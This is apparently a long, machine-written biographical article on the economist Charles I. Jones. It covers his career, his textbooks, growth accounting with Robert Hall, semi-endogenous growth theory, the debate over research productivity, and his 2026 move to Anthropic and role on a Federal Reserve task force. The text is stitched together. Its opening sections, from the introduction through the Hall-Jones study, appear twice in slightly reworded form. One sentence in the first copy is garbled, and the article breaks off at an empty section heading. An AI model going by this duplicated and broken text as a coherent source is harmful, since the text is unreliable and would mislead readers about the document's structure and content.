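# Charles I. Jones: career, growth theory and work on AI

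## Who is Charles I. Jones, and what has his career been?

Charles I. Jones, who goes by Chad, is an American economist who studies why living standards rise over decades and centuries. He is the STANCO 25 Professor of Economics at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business (GSB). Since 30 June 2026 he has been an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, while on leave from Stanford and from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a research network that includes many leading American economists. He became known for semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research produces growth but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. More recently he has written about how AI might affect growth and about the danger that it ends human life.

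Jones's job at Anthropic is easy to miss. His official profile, Stanford GSB's *Charles I. Jones*, did not mention it in late July 2026. Nor did his Stanford home page in mid-August, although it already listed the article that discloses the job, "AI and Our Economic Future". Taylor (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, announced the article as part of the journal's Summer 2026 issue. According to the author's note, which also appears in the Chinese translation, Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Anthropic contacted him about a job when the article was complete and in proofs. In the note, he also gives the date of his leave and says that Anthropic pays him.

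### The theory he met as a student

Jones finished his first degree at Harvard in 1989 and went on to a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The standard account of growth at the time came from Robert Solow, himself an MIT professor, who had published it in 1956. In Solow's model an economy's output Y depends on its capital K (machines, buildings), its labour L and the level of its technology A:

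Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α), with α at about one third.

If a country doubles the number of machines each worker has, output per worker rises by only about 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)), while the number of machines that wear out each year doubles. If the country keeps adding machines, it eventually spends all its saving on replacing old ones, and growth from accumulation stops. A country that raises its saving rate therefore reaches a higher level of income, but then grows no faster than before. Only a rising A can keep income per person growing indefinitely.

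In Solow's model, A rises at a given rate without anyone in the model doing anything to cause it. This omission is awkward because Solow himself calculated in 1957 that technical change accounted for roughly seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

Paul Romer supplied the missing part in 1990, when Jones was about a year into his doctorate. Romer started from the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Two engineers can't use the same lathe at the same time, but they can both use the same design for one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to the Public Affairs Council, Jones (2025) still used Romer's claim that ideas are special to present the theory of growth.

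To double a factory's output, a firm can build a second factory and hire the same number of workers again, without having to reinvent the product. Doubling capital and labour is thus enough to double output, and if the stock of ideas grows as well, output more than doubles. But under perfect competition, each machine and each worker earns what it adds to output, and with these returns to scale, those payments use up all the firm's revenue and leave nothing for the inventor. Romer's solution was to give inventors a patent or some other partial monopoly, so that they can charge more than the cost of production and pay for the research with the profit.

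The last piece is an equation for research. In Romer's version, the growth rate of A equals a constant times the amount of skilled labour working in research. Models like this, in which technical progress results from choices made inside the economy, such as spending on research, are known as endogenous growth theory. The equation implies that a subsidy that moves more people into research should make the economy grow faster forever. Jones disputed this in his two best-known early papers, both from 1995.

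### Stanford, Berkeley and back

Jones received his PhD in 1993. His *Curriculum Vita* (2026) lists Olivier Blanchard as his primary adviser and Stanley Fischer and Andrew Bernard as his other two advisers. Blanchard and Fischer were already prominent macroeconomists. Blanchard later became chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and Fischer became governor of the Bank of Israel and then vice chair of the Federal Reserve. Bernard became a regular co-author. In 1996 alone, he and Jones published four papers on whether productivity was converging across countries, states and industries. They found that rich countries were converging in services but hardly at all in manufacturing.

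Jones's first job was in Stanford's economics department, where he was an assistant professor from 1993 to 2001. He then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, with tenure, and became a full professor there in 2004. In January 2008 he returned to Stanford as a visitor at the business school. He joined its permanent faculty a year later and took up his present chair in April 2009. The visiting year probably explains why his own biography gives 2009 as the year he left Berkeley and the business school's gives 2008. The NBER made him a faculty research fellow in 1997 and a research associate in 2002.

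Much of Jones's influence on the field has come through editing and organising. He was a co-editor of *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, from July 2019 to June 2025, and before that he was an associate editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* for twenty years. From 1996 to 2016 he helped run the NBER's small group on economic growth, first with Alwyn Young and then Pete Klenow. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2019, and the Econometric Society made him a fellow in 2020. In 2021 he and Jihee Kim won the *Journal of Political Economy*'s Robert E. Lucas Jr. Prize for a paper on why the incomes of the very rich have grown faster than other incomes in some countries but not in others.

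He has also held positions at policy and research institutions. He was a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco from 2000 to 2025 and sat on the Congressional Budget Office's panel of economic advisers from 2012 to 2014. In June 2024 he became a senior research affiliate of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on how to do the most good. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, lists him as a non-resident senior fellow on its page *Chad Jones*.

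### The textbooks

Many more people know Jones through his two textbooks, both published by W.W. Norton, than through his papers. *Introduction to Economic Growth* came out in 1998 and reached its fourth edition in 2024, with Dietrich Vollrath as co-author. It is a short book for undergraduates who know some calculus. It begins with the facts about income across countries and over time, works through Solow's model, and then gives the economics of ideas a central place. It teaches Jones's modified version of Romer's model, so students learn the semi-endogenous theory as part of the standard material.

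*Macroeconomics* (2008; sixth edition, 2024) covers the whole subject and is distinctive for putting the long run first. Students study a model of production, then the Solow model, then a full chapter on growth and ideas before they reach recessions and central banks. That chapter presents a simplified Romer model that needs only algebra, whereas Romer's work had until then been taught mostly in graduate courses. The financial crisis broke in the year the first edition appeared, which was unlucky timing for a book that starts with the long run. Jones published a special crisis update in 2010, a year before the second edition.

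### Income gaps and the allocation of talent

Jones's research includes work on the basic theory of growth, inequality, measures of welfare beyond GDP, and why health spending rises as countries get richer. Huiyu Li, who took his growth class at Stanford, listed these topics when introducing *AI and Economic Growth*, a seminar he gave for the San Francisco Fed.

Robert Hall and Jones published the first in 1999, under the title "Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output per Worker than Others?" They took 127 countries in 1988 and split output per worker into three parts that multiply together:

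Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × h × A

The first part measures how much capital a country has relative to its output. The second, h, is human capital per worker, which they calculated from years of schooling and from what an extra year of schooling typically adds to wages. A is productivity, and they had no direct measure of it. It is whatever remains after the other two. (They used capital relative to output, and not capital per worker, because a more productive country will build more machines as a result of being productive, and they wanted productivity to get the credit for those.)

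The average American worker produced about 35 times as much as the average worker in Niger. Capital accounted for a factor of 1.5, schooling for a factor of 3.1, and productivity for the remaining factor of 7.7. With American capital intensity and schooling, workers in Niger would still have produced less than a seventh of what Americans did.

Hall and Jones explained the large differences in productivity by differences in "social infrastructure", meaning institutions and government policies that reward people for producing things instead of taking them from others. They measured it with an index of protection against theft, corruption and expropriation, together with an index of openness to trade. Because rich countries can afford better courts, the causation might run from income to institutions. Hall and Jones therefore used only the variation in social infrastructure that they could predict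 from factors such as a country's distance from the equator and the share of its people who speak English or another major Western European language. They assumed that these factors reflect the historical reach of Western European influence and do not result from present income. With this method, they found that social infrastructure had a large effect.

The accounting half of the paper seems to me more secure than the other half only in showing that measured capital and schooling don't explain the gap.

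## Who is Charles I. Jones, and what has his career been?

Charles I. Jones, who goes by Chad, is an American economist who studies why living standards rise over decades and centuries. He is the STANCO 25 Professor of Economics at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business (GSB). Since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford and from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a research network that includes many leading American economists, and has been an employee of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He became known for semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research produces growth but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. More recently he has written about how AI might affect growth and about the risk that it causes human extinction.

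Jones's official profile, Stanford GSB's *Charles I. Jones*, did not mention his Anthropic job in late July 2026. His Stanford University home page did not mention it in mid-August either, although it already listed the article that discloses the job, "AI and Our Economic Future". Taylor (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, announced the article as part of the journal's Summer 2026 issue. According to the author's note, which also appears in the Chinese translation, Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Anthropic contacted him about a job when the article was complete and in proofs.

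### The theory he met as a student

Jones finished his first degree at Harvard in 1989 and went on to a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The standard account of growth at the time came from Robert Solow, himself an MIT professor, who had published it in 1956. In Solow's model an economy's output Y depends on its capital K (machines, buildings), its labour L and the level of its technology A:

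Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α), with α at about one third.

If a country doubles the number of machines per worker, output per worker rises by only about 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)), while the number of machines that wear out each year doubles. If it keeps adding machines, it eventually needs all its saving to replace old ones, and growth from accumulation stops. A country that raises its saving rate therefore grows faster only for a while, and ends up with a higher income but the same growth rate as before. Income per person can grow indefinitely only if A keeps rising.

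In Solow's model, technology (A) rises at a given rate, whatever people in the model do. Leaving out the cause is awkward, because Solow himself calculated in 1957 that technical change accounted for roughly seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

Paul Romer supplied the missing part in 1990, when Jones was about a year into his doctorate. Romer started from the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Two engineers can't use the same lathe at once, but everybody can use the same design for a lathe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to the Public Affairs Council, Jones (2025) still explained growth theory through Romer's claim that ideas are special.

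To double a factory's output, a firm can build a second factory and hire the same number of workers again, without inventing the product a second time. Doubling capital and labour is therefore enough to double output, and if the stock of ideas grows as well, output more than doubles. Under perfect competition, each machine and each worker earns what it adds to output, and with these returns to scale the payments use up all the firm's revenue, leaving nothing for the inventor. Romer's solution was to give inventors a patent or some other partial monopoly, so that they can charge more than the cost of production and use the profit to pay for the research.

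The last piece is an equation for research. In Romer's version, the growth rate of A equals a constant times the amount of skilled labour working in research. This makes it an example of endogenous growth theory, in which technical progress results from choices made inside the economy, such as spending on research. The equation also implies that a subsidy that moves more people into research should make the economy grow faster forever. Jones's two best-known early papers, both from 1995, disputed that implication.

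### Stanford, Berkeley and back

Jones received his PhD in 1993. His *Curriculum Vita* (2026) lists Olivier Blanchard as his primary adviser and Stanley Fischer and Andrew Bernard as his other advisers. Blanchard and Fischer were already prominent macroeconomists. Blanchard later became chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and Fischer became governor of the Bank of Israel and then vice chair of the Federal Reserve. Bernard became a regular co-author. In 1996 alone, he and Jones published four papers on whether productivity was converging across countries, states and industries. One finding was that rich countries were catching up with each other in services but hardly at all in manufacturing.

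His first job was as an assistant professor in Stanford's economics department, from 1993 to 2001. He then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, with tenure, and became a full professor there in 2004. In January 2008 he returned to Stanford as a visitor at the business school. He joined its permanent faculty a year later and took up his current chair in April 2009. The visiting year probably explains why biographies disagree about when he left Berkeley. Jones gives the year as 2009, while Stanford GSB gives it as 2008. The NBER made him a faculty research fellow in 1997 and a research associate in 2002.

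Jones was also a co-editor of *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, from July 2019 to June 2025, and before that spent twenty years as an associate editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. From 1996 to 2016 he helped run the NBER's small group on economic growth, first with Alwyn Young and then with Pete Klenow. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2019, and the Econometric Society made him a fellow in 2020. In 2021 he and Jihee Kim won the *Journal of Political Economy*'s Robert E. Lucas Jr. Prize for a paper on inequality among top incomes.

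Jones was a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco from 2000 to 2025, and sat on the Congressional Budget Office's panel of economic advisers from 2012 to 2014. In June 2024 he became a senior research affiliate of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on how to do the most good. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, lists him as a non-resident senior fellow on its page *Chad Jones*.

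### The textbooks

Students usually first meet Jones through his two textbooks, both published by W.W. Norton. *Introduction to Economic Growth* came out in 1998 and reached its fourth edition in 2024, with Dietrich Vollrath as co-author. The book is short and written for undergraduates who know some calculus. It begins with the facts about income across countries and over time, works through Solow's model, and then gives the economics of ideas a central place. It uses Jones's modified version of Romer's model, so students learn the semi-endogenous theory as part of the standard material.

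*Macroeconomics* (2008; sixth edition, 2024) covers the whole subject and is distinctive for putting the long run first. Students study a model of production, the Solow model, and then a full chapter on growth and ideas, with a simplified Romer model that needs only algebra, before they reach recessions and central banks. The financial crisis broke the year the first edition appeared, which was unlucky timing for a book with these priorities. Jones published a crisis update in 2010, a year before the second edition.

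### Income gaps and the allocation of talent

Huiyu Li, who took Jones's growth class at Stanford, summarized his research when introducing *AI and Economic Growth*, a seminar he gave for the San Francisco Fed. Li's list included the basic theory of growth, inequality, measures of growth beyond GDP, and the reasons health spending rises as countries get richer.

Robert Hall and Jones published the first in 1999, under the title "Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output per Worker than Others?" They took 127 countries in 1988 and split output per worker into three parts that multiply together:

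Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × h × A

The first part reflects how much capital a country has relative to its output. The second, h, is human capital per worker, which they calculated from years of schooling and from what an extra year of schooling typically adds to wages. A is productivity, and they had no direct measure of it. It is whatever remains after the other two. (They used capital relative to output, and not capital per worker, because a country that becomes more productive will build more machines as a result, and they wanted productivity to get the credit for those.)

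The average American worker produced about 35 times as much as the average worker in Niger. Capital accounted for a factor of 1.5, schooling for a factor of 3.1, and productivity for the remaining factor of 7.7. With American capital intensity and schooling, workers in Niger would still have produced less than a seventh of what Americans did.

Hall and Jones attributed the large differences in productivity between countries to "social infrastructure", by which they meant institutions and government policies that reward people for producing things instead of taking them from others. But rich countries can afford better courts, so the causation might run from income to institutions. To address this, they used only the variation in social infrastructure that they could predict from factors such as a country's distance from the equator and the share of its people who speak English or another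 major Western European language. They reasoned that these factors reflect the historical reach of Western European influence and that present income did not cause them. They found that social infrastructure had a large effect.

The accounting is more reliable than the causal claim. But because A is a remainder, it includes any error in the other two parts, for instance if a year of school teaches less in a poor country than in a rich one. The causal claim requires that distance from the equator affect output only through institutions, and malaria and poor soils are reasons to doubt that.

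In the second study, published in *Econometrica* in 2019, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Jones and Klenow examined how much the United States used to lower its productivity by putting people in the wrong jobs. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960, but 62 percent in 2010. The economists reasoned that inborn talent for medicine and law can't have shifted between groups in fifty years, so many women and black men who would have made good doctors in 1960 must have been doing something else.

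To quantify this, they built a model in which people differ in how good they would be at each occupation and choose the one that suits them best, subject to distortions. Employers may discriminate, schools and training may be harder for some groups to get into, and social norms may put a group off an occupation. They then used census data on the jobs and wages of white and black men and women to estimate the size of these distortions. The estimates rely heavily on how many people from each group enter an occupation, relative to white men, because wages alone would be misleading. If only the most brilliant women become lawyers, for example, they will earn quite well, and the pay gap won't fully reflect the barrier that kept other women out.

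Finally, they reran the model with the barriers held at their 1960 level. Depending on the specification, the improved allocation of talent accounted for 20 to 40 percent of the growth in market output per person over the half-century. The crucial assumption is that talent has the same distribution in every group, which is hard to dispute for medicine and law but less plausible for jobs that need physical strength.

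### Joining Anthropic

Jones is a senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) and works at the Anthropic Institute, which SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* describes as a research arm of Anthropic. AI companies hired him and two other economics professors within a few months of each other. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, names the others as Anton Korinek, who also went to Anthropic, and Alexander Imas, who went to Google. All three are on leave from their universities, and their job is to help produce research for decision-makers in government and business. The institute's work includes a set of scenarios for the economy, which Nolan reported on in September 2026 in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*.

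The best argument for an economist to take such a post is access to data. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on workers, told Tiku she was confident the new recruits would push their employers to release more data, and noted that Anthropic already shares data on how people use Claude. Jack Clark, the head of the Anthropic Institute, has said that its research improves the world's data even when the findings reflect badly on AI. However, Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, pointed out that records of how people use a chatbot don't help much in predicting who will lose a job.

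Kinder also worried that the public would lose something if the recruits could no longer speak freely, because few experts have both the knowledge and the public's trust. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic itself backs, was blunter, comparing economists at AI companies to a climate researcher at Exxon. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry had forbidden them to publish, but he would not name the firms, and nothing in his account concerns Jones. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, raises the broader concern that as professors and students leave for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

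It's difficult to see how the salary could have affected the work Jones has already done. He published on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Ben Jones in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, and his papers on existential risk also came before the job. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Tiku that the prospect of being hired can alone narrow what academics choose to study and recommend. That could in principle apply to work from before the offer, and the dates in an author's note can't rule it out. But it applies to nearly everyone in the field, and there is no particular sign of it in Jones's case. His future work is harder to judge, since outsiders rarely learn about the papers a company decides to hold back.

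The question of Jones's independence became political within days. On 9 July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that he would co-lead its task force on productivity and jobs, one of five that Kevin Warsh, the new chair, had set up to review how the central bank works. His co-leaders were the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. The Fed disclosed in the announcement that Jones was on leave at Anthropic, and Anthropic told Tiku that he serves as an independent expert.

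At a hearing on 15 July, Senator Raphael Warnock asked Warsh whether the group would include anyone with a different view of AI, such as a representative of workers. Warsh replied that one member was an academic, meaning Jones. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), dated 12 August, Warnock and five colleagues answered that this academic was currently at Anthropic, and that all three leaders had direct financial ties to the AI industry. They asked Warsh to add people without such ties before the task force made any recommendations. The senators did not criticise Jones's research, but his move to Anthropic had made it easy for them to reject Warsh's presentation of him as the panel's independent voice. The task force was still at work on 21 November, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates*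 (2026), and had not yet resolved who would gain from AI or how widely it would change employment.

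## What did he change in the theory of economic growth?

In Jones's version of Romer's model, a country that moves more people into research ends up richer than it would have been otherwise, but its growth rate eventually returns to its earlier level. He reached this conclusion by comparing Romer's equation with a century of American data.

### The acceleration that never came

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, found that a straight line fitted to the logarithm of American GDP per person from 1880 to 1929, then extended to 1987, overestimates the actual 1987 figure by only about 5 percent. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards.

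Many of the things that endogenous growth theorists named as causes of faster growth, including schooling, trade and research, increased a great deal after the Second World War. Jones used these increases to test their theories. If a permanent rise in some variable raises growth permanently, and growth hasn't risen, then either the variable hasn't risen much or something else has kept offsetting its effect.

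Romer's model does very badly on this test. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Romer's model, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so an economy growing at 2 percent a year in 1950 should have been growing at about 10 percent by the late 1980s. Economists use the term "scale effect" for the prediction that an economy with more researchers grows permanently faster. In Japan the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP, the usual measure of A) fell. The number of researchers also rose in France and Germany. Adding the four countries together gives the same result, which matters because ideas cross borders and a single country may be the wrong unit for such a test.

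The formal statistics are weaker evidence of steady growth than the straight line. Annual growth rates vary so much that Jones couldn't rule out a rise of 1.88 percentage points in American growth between the period before 1929 and the period after 1950. In six of the fourteen other rich countries he examined, growth was significantly higher after the Second World War, although the war had badly damaged five of those six and the extra growth mostly faded. These results still give the scale effect little support, because a rise of 1.88 points would only have doubled American growth, and the model requires it to quintuple.

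Jones also tested older models in which growth comes from accumulating capital, including skills. Investment in equipment rose from just over 4 percent of GDP to more than 7 percent in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, but growth again did not speed up. He estimated that a permanent rise in investment lifts growth for eight to ten years at most.

### The idea equation

A few months later came Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, which kept Romer's explanation of why firms pay for research and changed the equation for what the research produces. In its general form the new equation is:

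new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers (not the whole workforce, as in Solow's model), A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is one half, they find only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them are working toward the same discovery.

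The most important exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect present research. They make new ideas easier to find when φ is positive, as the microscope did for biologists, and harder to find when φ is negative, because people found the easy ideas first. When φ is zero, the two effects cancel.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

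If φ equals 1, the denominator is 1 whatever happens to A, and growth depends only on the number of researchers. That is Romer's case, and it produces the scale effect. If φ is less than 1, the denominator grows along with A, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. For the growth rate to hold steady, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. When the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn, while the bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives:

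long-run growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ)

The share of people who work in research does not appear in this formula. For a few decades the number of researchers can grow faster than the population, because a rising share of people go into research, but that share can't pass 100 percent. In the long run, n is therefore the growth rate of the population. This is why the theory is only *semi*-endogenous. People still do research for profit, but the long-run growth rate depends on something that economic policy usually leaves alone. (A policy that changed the birth rate would be an exception.)

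Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses roughly λ = 1 and φ = −2 to fit the American economy as a whole. With these values, 1−φ is 3, so ideas grow a third as fast as the number of researchers. Ideas grow by 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent, and by a third of a percent if it grows by 1 percent.

Suppose the number of researchers is growing by 3 percent a year and the government doubles the share of people in research. At first the growth rate of ideas doubles too, from 1 percent to 2 percent. Ideas then accumulate faster, so further improvements become harder sooner, and after about 14 years the growth rate has fallen halfway back, to 1.5 percent. Eventually it returns to 1 percent, with A about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (a factor of 2^(1/3)). If φ were 1 and growth stayed at 2 percent, A would be 2.7 times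 as high after a century as it would have been at 1 percent, and the gap would still be widening.

Population matters in this theory because ideas are nonrival. A person's income depends on capital per worker and on the total number of ideas, and more people find more ideas. The relevant population is that of all the countries able to advance the technological frontier, because a country such as Singapore uses ideas from everywhere. A country with a fast-growing population therefore need not get rich quickly. Across countries, faster population growth goes with slower income growth. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, attributes this to capital, since a country with more new workers each year has to spread its investment more thinly.

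### Another way to remove the scale effect

Many growth theorists disliked the conclusion that policy can't change long-run growth. In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt proposed models that avoid both this conclusion and the scale effect. In their models, firms can improve existing products or add new ones, and a larger population brings more products. An economy with five times as many researchers and five times as many products has the same number of researchers working on each product, so it grows no faster. But a subsidy that moves a larger share of people into research puts more researchers on each product, which raises growth permanently. Growth can also continue with a constant population. Economists usually call these models Schumpeterian, or fully endogenous.

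Jones replied in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?* (1998; in print 1999), which put these models and his own into one framework. He let the number of products equal the population raised to some power, b. The rival models require both b and φ to equal exactly 1, a requirement Jones later called a double knife-edge. If b is less than 1, the number of researchers per product keeps rising and the scale effect returns. If b is more than 1, research on each product falls towards zero, and long-run growth again depends on population growth.

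There is some reason to expect b to be near 1, since twice as many people means twice as many who might start a firm with a new product. Jones's theory also relies on an exact proportionality, because population grows at a steady rate only if births are proportional to the number of people. He answers that people, like bacteria, do reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nobody has found a similar reason why each idea should produce new ideas at a fixed rate. He's right about the biology, but the number of children each person has can change, and it has been falling.

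### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In the rival models, research spreads over ever more products, so research productivity could be falling for the country as a whole while staying constant for each product. That made the national figures much less informative, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied individual products and firms as well as the whole economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

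They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers producing it. They calculated that number by dividing R&D spending by the average income of men with college degrees. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired, so a less talented, worse-paid researcher counts as less than one.

Research effort in the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, according to the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, so most of its fall reflects the rise in effort. Growth itself declined by less than half. The 41-fold figure also assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ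 = 1). With λ at three quarters, the fall would still be about 19-fold.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35 percent a year, held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, including some, such as Fairchild, that mattered in the 1970s but have since faded. Effective research had risen 18-fold, so each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Depending on which spending they counted as chip research, the industry-wide increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold.

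They found similar declines in crops and medicine. But research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, and one of two measures for cotton increased over the whole period. The published claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they looked is therefore a little too strong. Fewer than 5 percent of listed companies had even roughly constant research productivity over several decades.

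This is awkward for the Schumpeterian models, which assume constant research productivity within each product. Defenders can still reply that a company with a growing research budget may be spreading it over more and more products. That reply is much weaker for chip density or corn yield per acre, where researchers have been trying to improve the same thing all along.

The case studies also show that φ varies widely. It is about 0.8 for chips, compared with −2 for the whole economy. Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors because the industry advanced so far, not because each percentage point of progress made the next much harder. If the whole economy had a φ of 0.8 and long-run growth of 1 percent, half of the extra growth from doubling research would remain after 200 years. The two theories would then imply much the same policies over any period that a government plans for.

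### The case for the rivals

In *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2007), Ha and Howitt used Jones's own method to argue against his theory. Between the early 1950s and 2000 the number of researchers kept rising, but its growth rate fell threefold. If productivity growth depends on the growth of research, it should eventually have fallen too, but it showed no downward trend. The United States spent between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP on R&D in every year from 1957 to 2000. In a Schumpeterian model, spending a steady share of GDP on R&D produces steady growth, as it did in the United States.

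Ha and Howitt then tested whether the series that each theory links stay together over time (that is, whether they are cointegrated). They found no sign of the link that Jones's theory requires between productivity and the amount of research, but did find the Schumpeterian link between R&D and GDP. Finally, they fitted both models to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 and 1995 and forecast productivity from each date to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice the Schumpeterian model's, because it kept forecasting a slowdown that didn't happen.

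Ha and Howitt's evidence has weak points, several of which they raise themselves. Failing to detect a link doesn't prove that there isn't one, and fifty years may be too short to see past the long adjustments in Jones's theory. When they excluded military and space research, the trends favoured Jones's theory, although the forecasts and most other tests still didn't. The share of workers doing research also rose throughout the period, which fits the Schumpeterian account badly, so their case depends on measuring research by spending rather than by people. Their data end in 2000, and American productivity growth slowed from about 2003, even though R&D later rose above 3 percent of GDP. One slowdown can have many causes, but Ha and Howitt had counted the semi-endogenous model's prediction of a slowdown against it.

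Later tests have produced conflicting results. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R&D growth models with regional implications*, finds support for Schumpeterian growth in American data from 1960 to 2007. In South Africa, *Accounting for Productivity Growth* finds it in chemicals, machinery and basic iron and steel, but not in the rest of manufacturing. Herzer argues that earlier work could wrongly conclude that the R&D share is stable if its tests looked back over too few years. Using a method meant to avoid this, he finds strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth. Because the results change this much with the method, a few decades of annual data probably can't settle the dispute. The product-level evidence, which favours Jones, therefore deserves more weight.

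### Why American growth might slow

The slowdown in those forecasts also follows from Jones's 2002 paper. If long-run growth is only a fraction of population growth, it is odd that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for so long. Jones attributes this to decades of increases, one after another or together, in several things that can each raise growth only temporarily. A long enough series of these boosts looks like steady growth. In 1940 less than a quarter of American adults had finished high school, and by 1993 more than 80 percent had. The share of the workforce in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. Jones calculated that such changes accounted for more than 80 percent of American growth from 1950 to 1993, and the growth of the world's population for less than 20 percent.

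Jones updated the calculation for a 2022 review article to include the better allocation of talent that he had measured with Hsieh, Hurst and Klenow.

| Source of growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
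| More capital relative to output | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely. If everything else levelled off, growth would eventually fall from 2 percent a year to about a third of a percent. Schooling has already begun to level off. The shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have changed little since the 1990s.

Jones describes these numbers as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the largest of them is the least certain. He inferred the 0.7 points from research by assuming that each 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent, then crediting the rising research share with whatever growth in ideas remained after population growth. A different assumption would change how much growth is credited to the research share and how much to population. The estimate for schooling is firmer, because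 economists have good data on years of education and what they add to wages.

### If the population shrinks

Even growth of a third of a percent requires a growing population, and in rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average. Jones worked out the consequences in a 2022 article, "The End of Economic Growth? Unintended Consequences of a Declining Population". With a constant population, the idea equation still gives growth that slows but never ends, and income can rise without limit. If the population shrinks at a steady rate, however, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling.

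The reason is that the total amount of research still to come is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to about 100 years' work by today's researchers. If λ = 1 and φ = −2, as before, and ideas are growing by 1 percent a year when the decline begins, the stock of ideas will rise by about 59 percent in total. In Romer's equation, where φ = 1, the stock also levels off, at 2.7 times its starting level. Living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet, after a book on falling birth rates by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

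He also asked whether a government could prevent it. Parents decide how many children to have without considering the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else, which is a case for encouraging larger families. In his model, however, if a society waits too long to act, even the best policy can leave the population shrinking.

This result concerns the very long run, and it assumes that birth rates stay below replacement for centuries, which nobody can know. In the meantime, the number of researchers can grow even while the population falls. China and India have many talented people who never had the chance to do research, and women are still under-represented among inventors. Jones calls the search for such people "finding new Einsteins" and thinks it could keep growth from slowing for some time. But the share of people who do research can't rise forever, so growth without a growing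 population would eventually need something other than people, such as AI, to do the research.

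## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he expect it to do to growth?

In Jones's theory, long-run growth depends on the supply of researchers, which may soon stop growing. Machines that do research would add to that supply, and a company can copy a program far faster than a country can raise and educate a scientist. In a talk to the Public Affairs Council, Jones (2025) compared the economy to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the runners must keep running to stay in the same place. He said it takes ever more research to keep growth at 2 percent, and that AI could help.

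### A conference in Toronto

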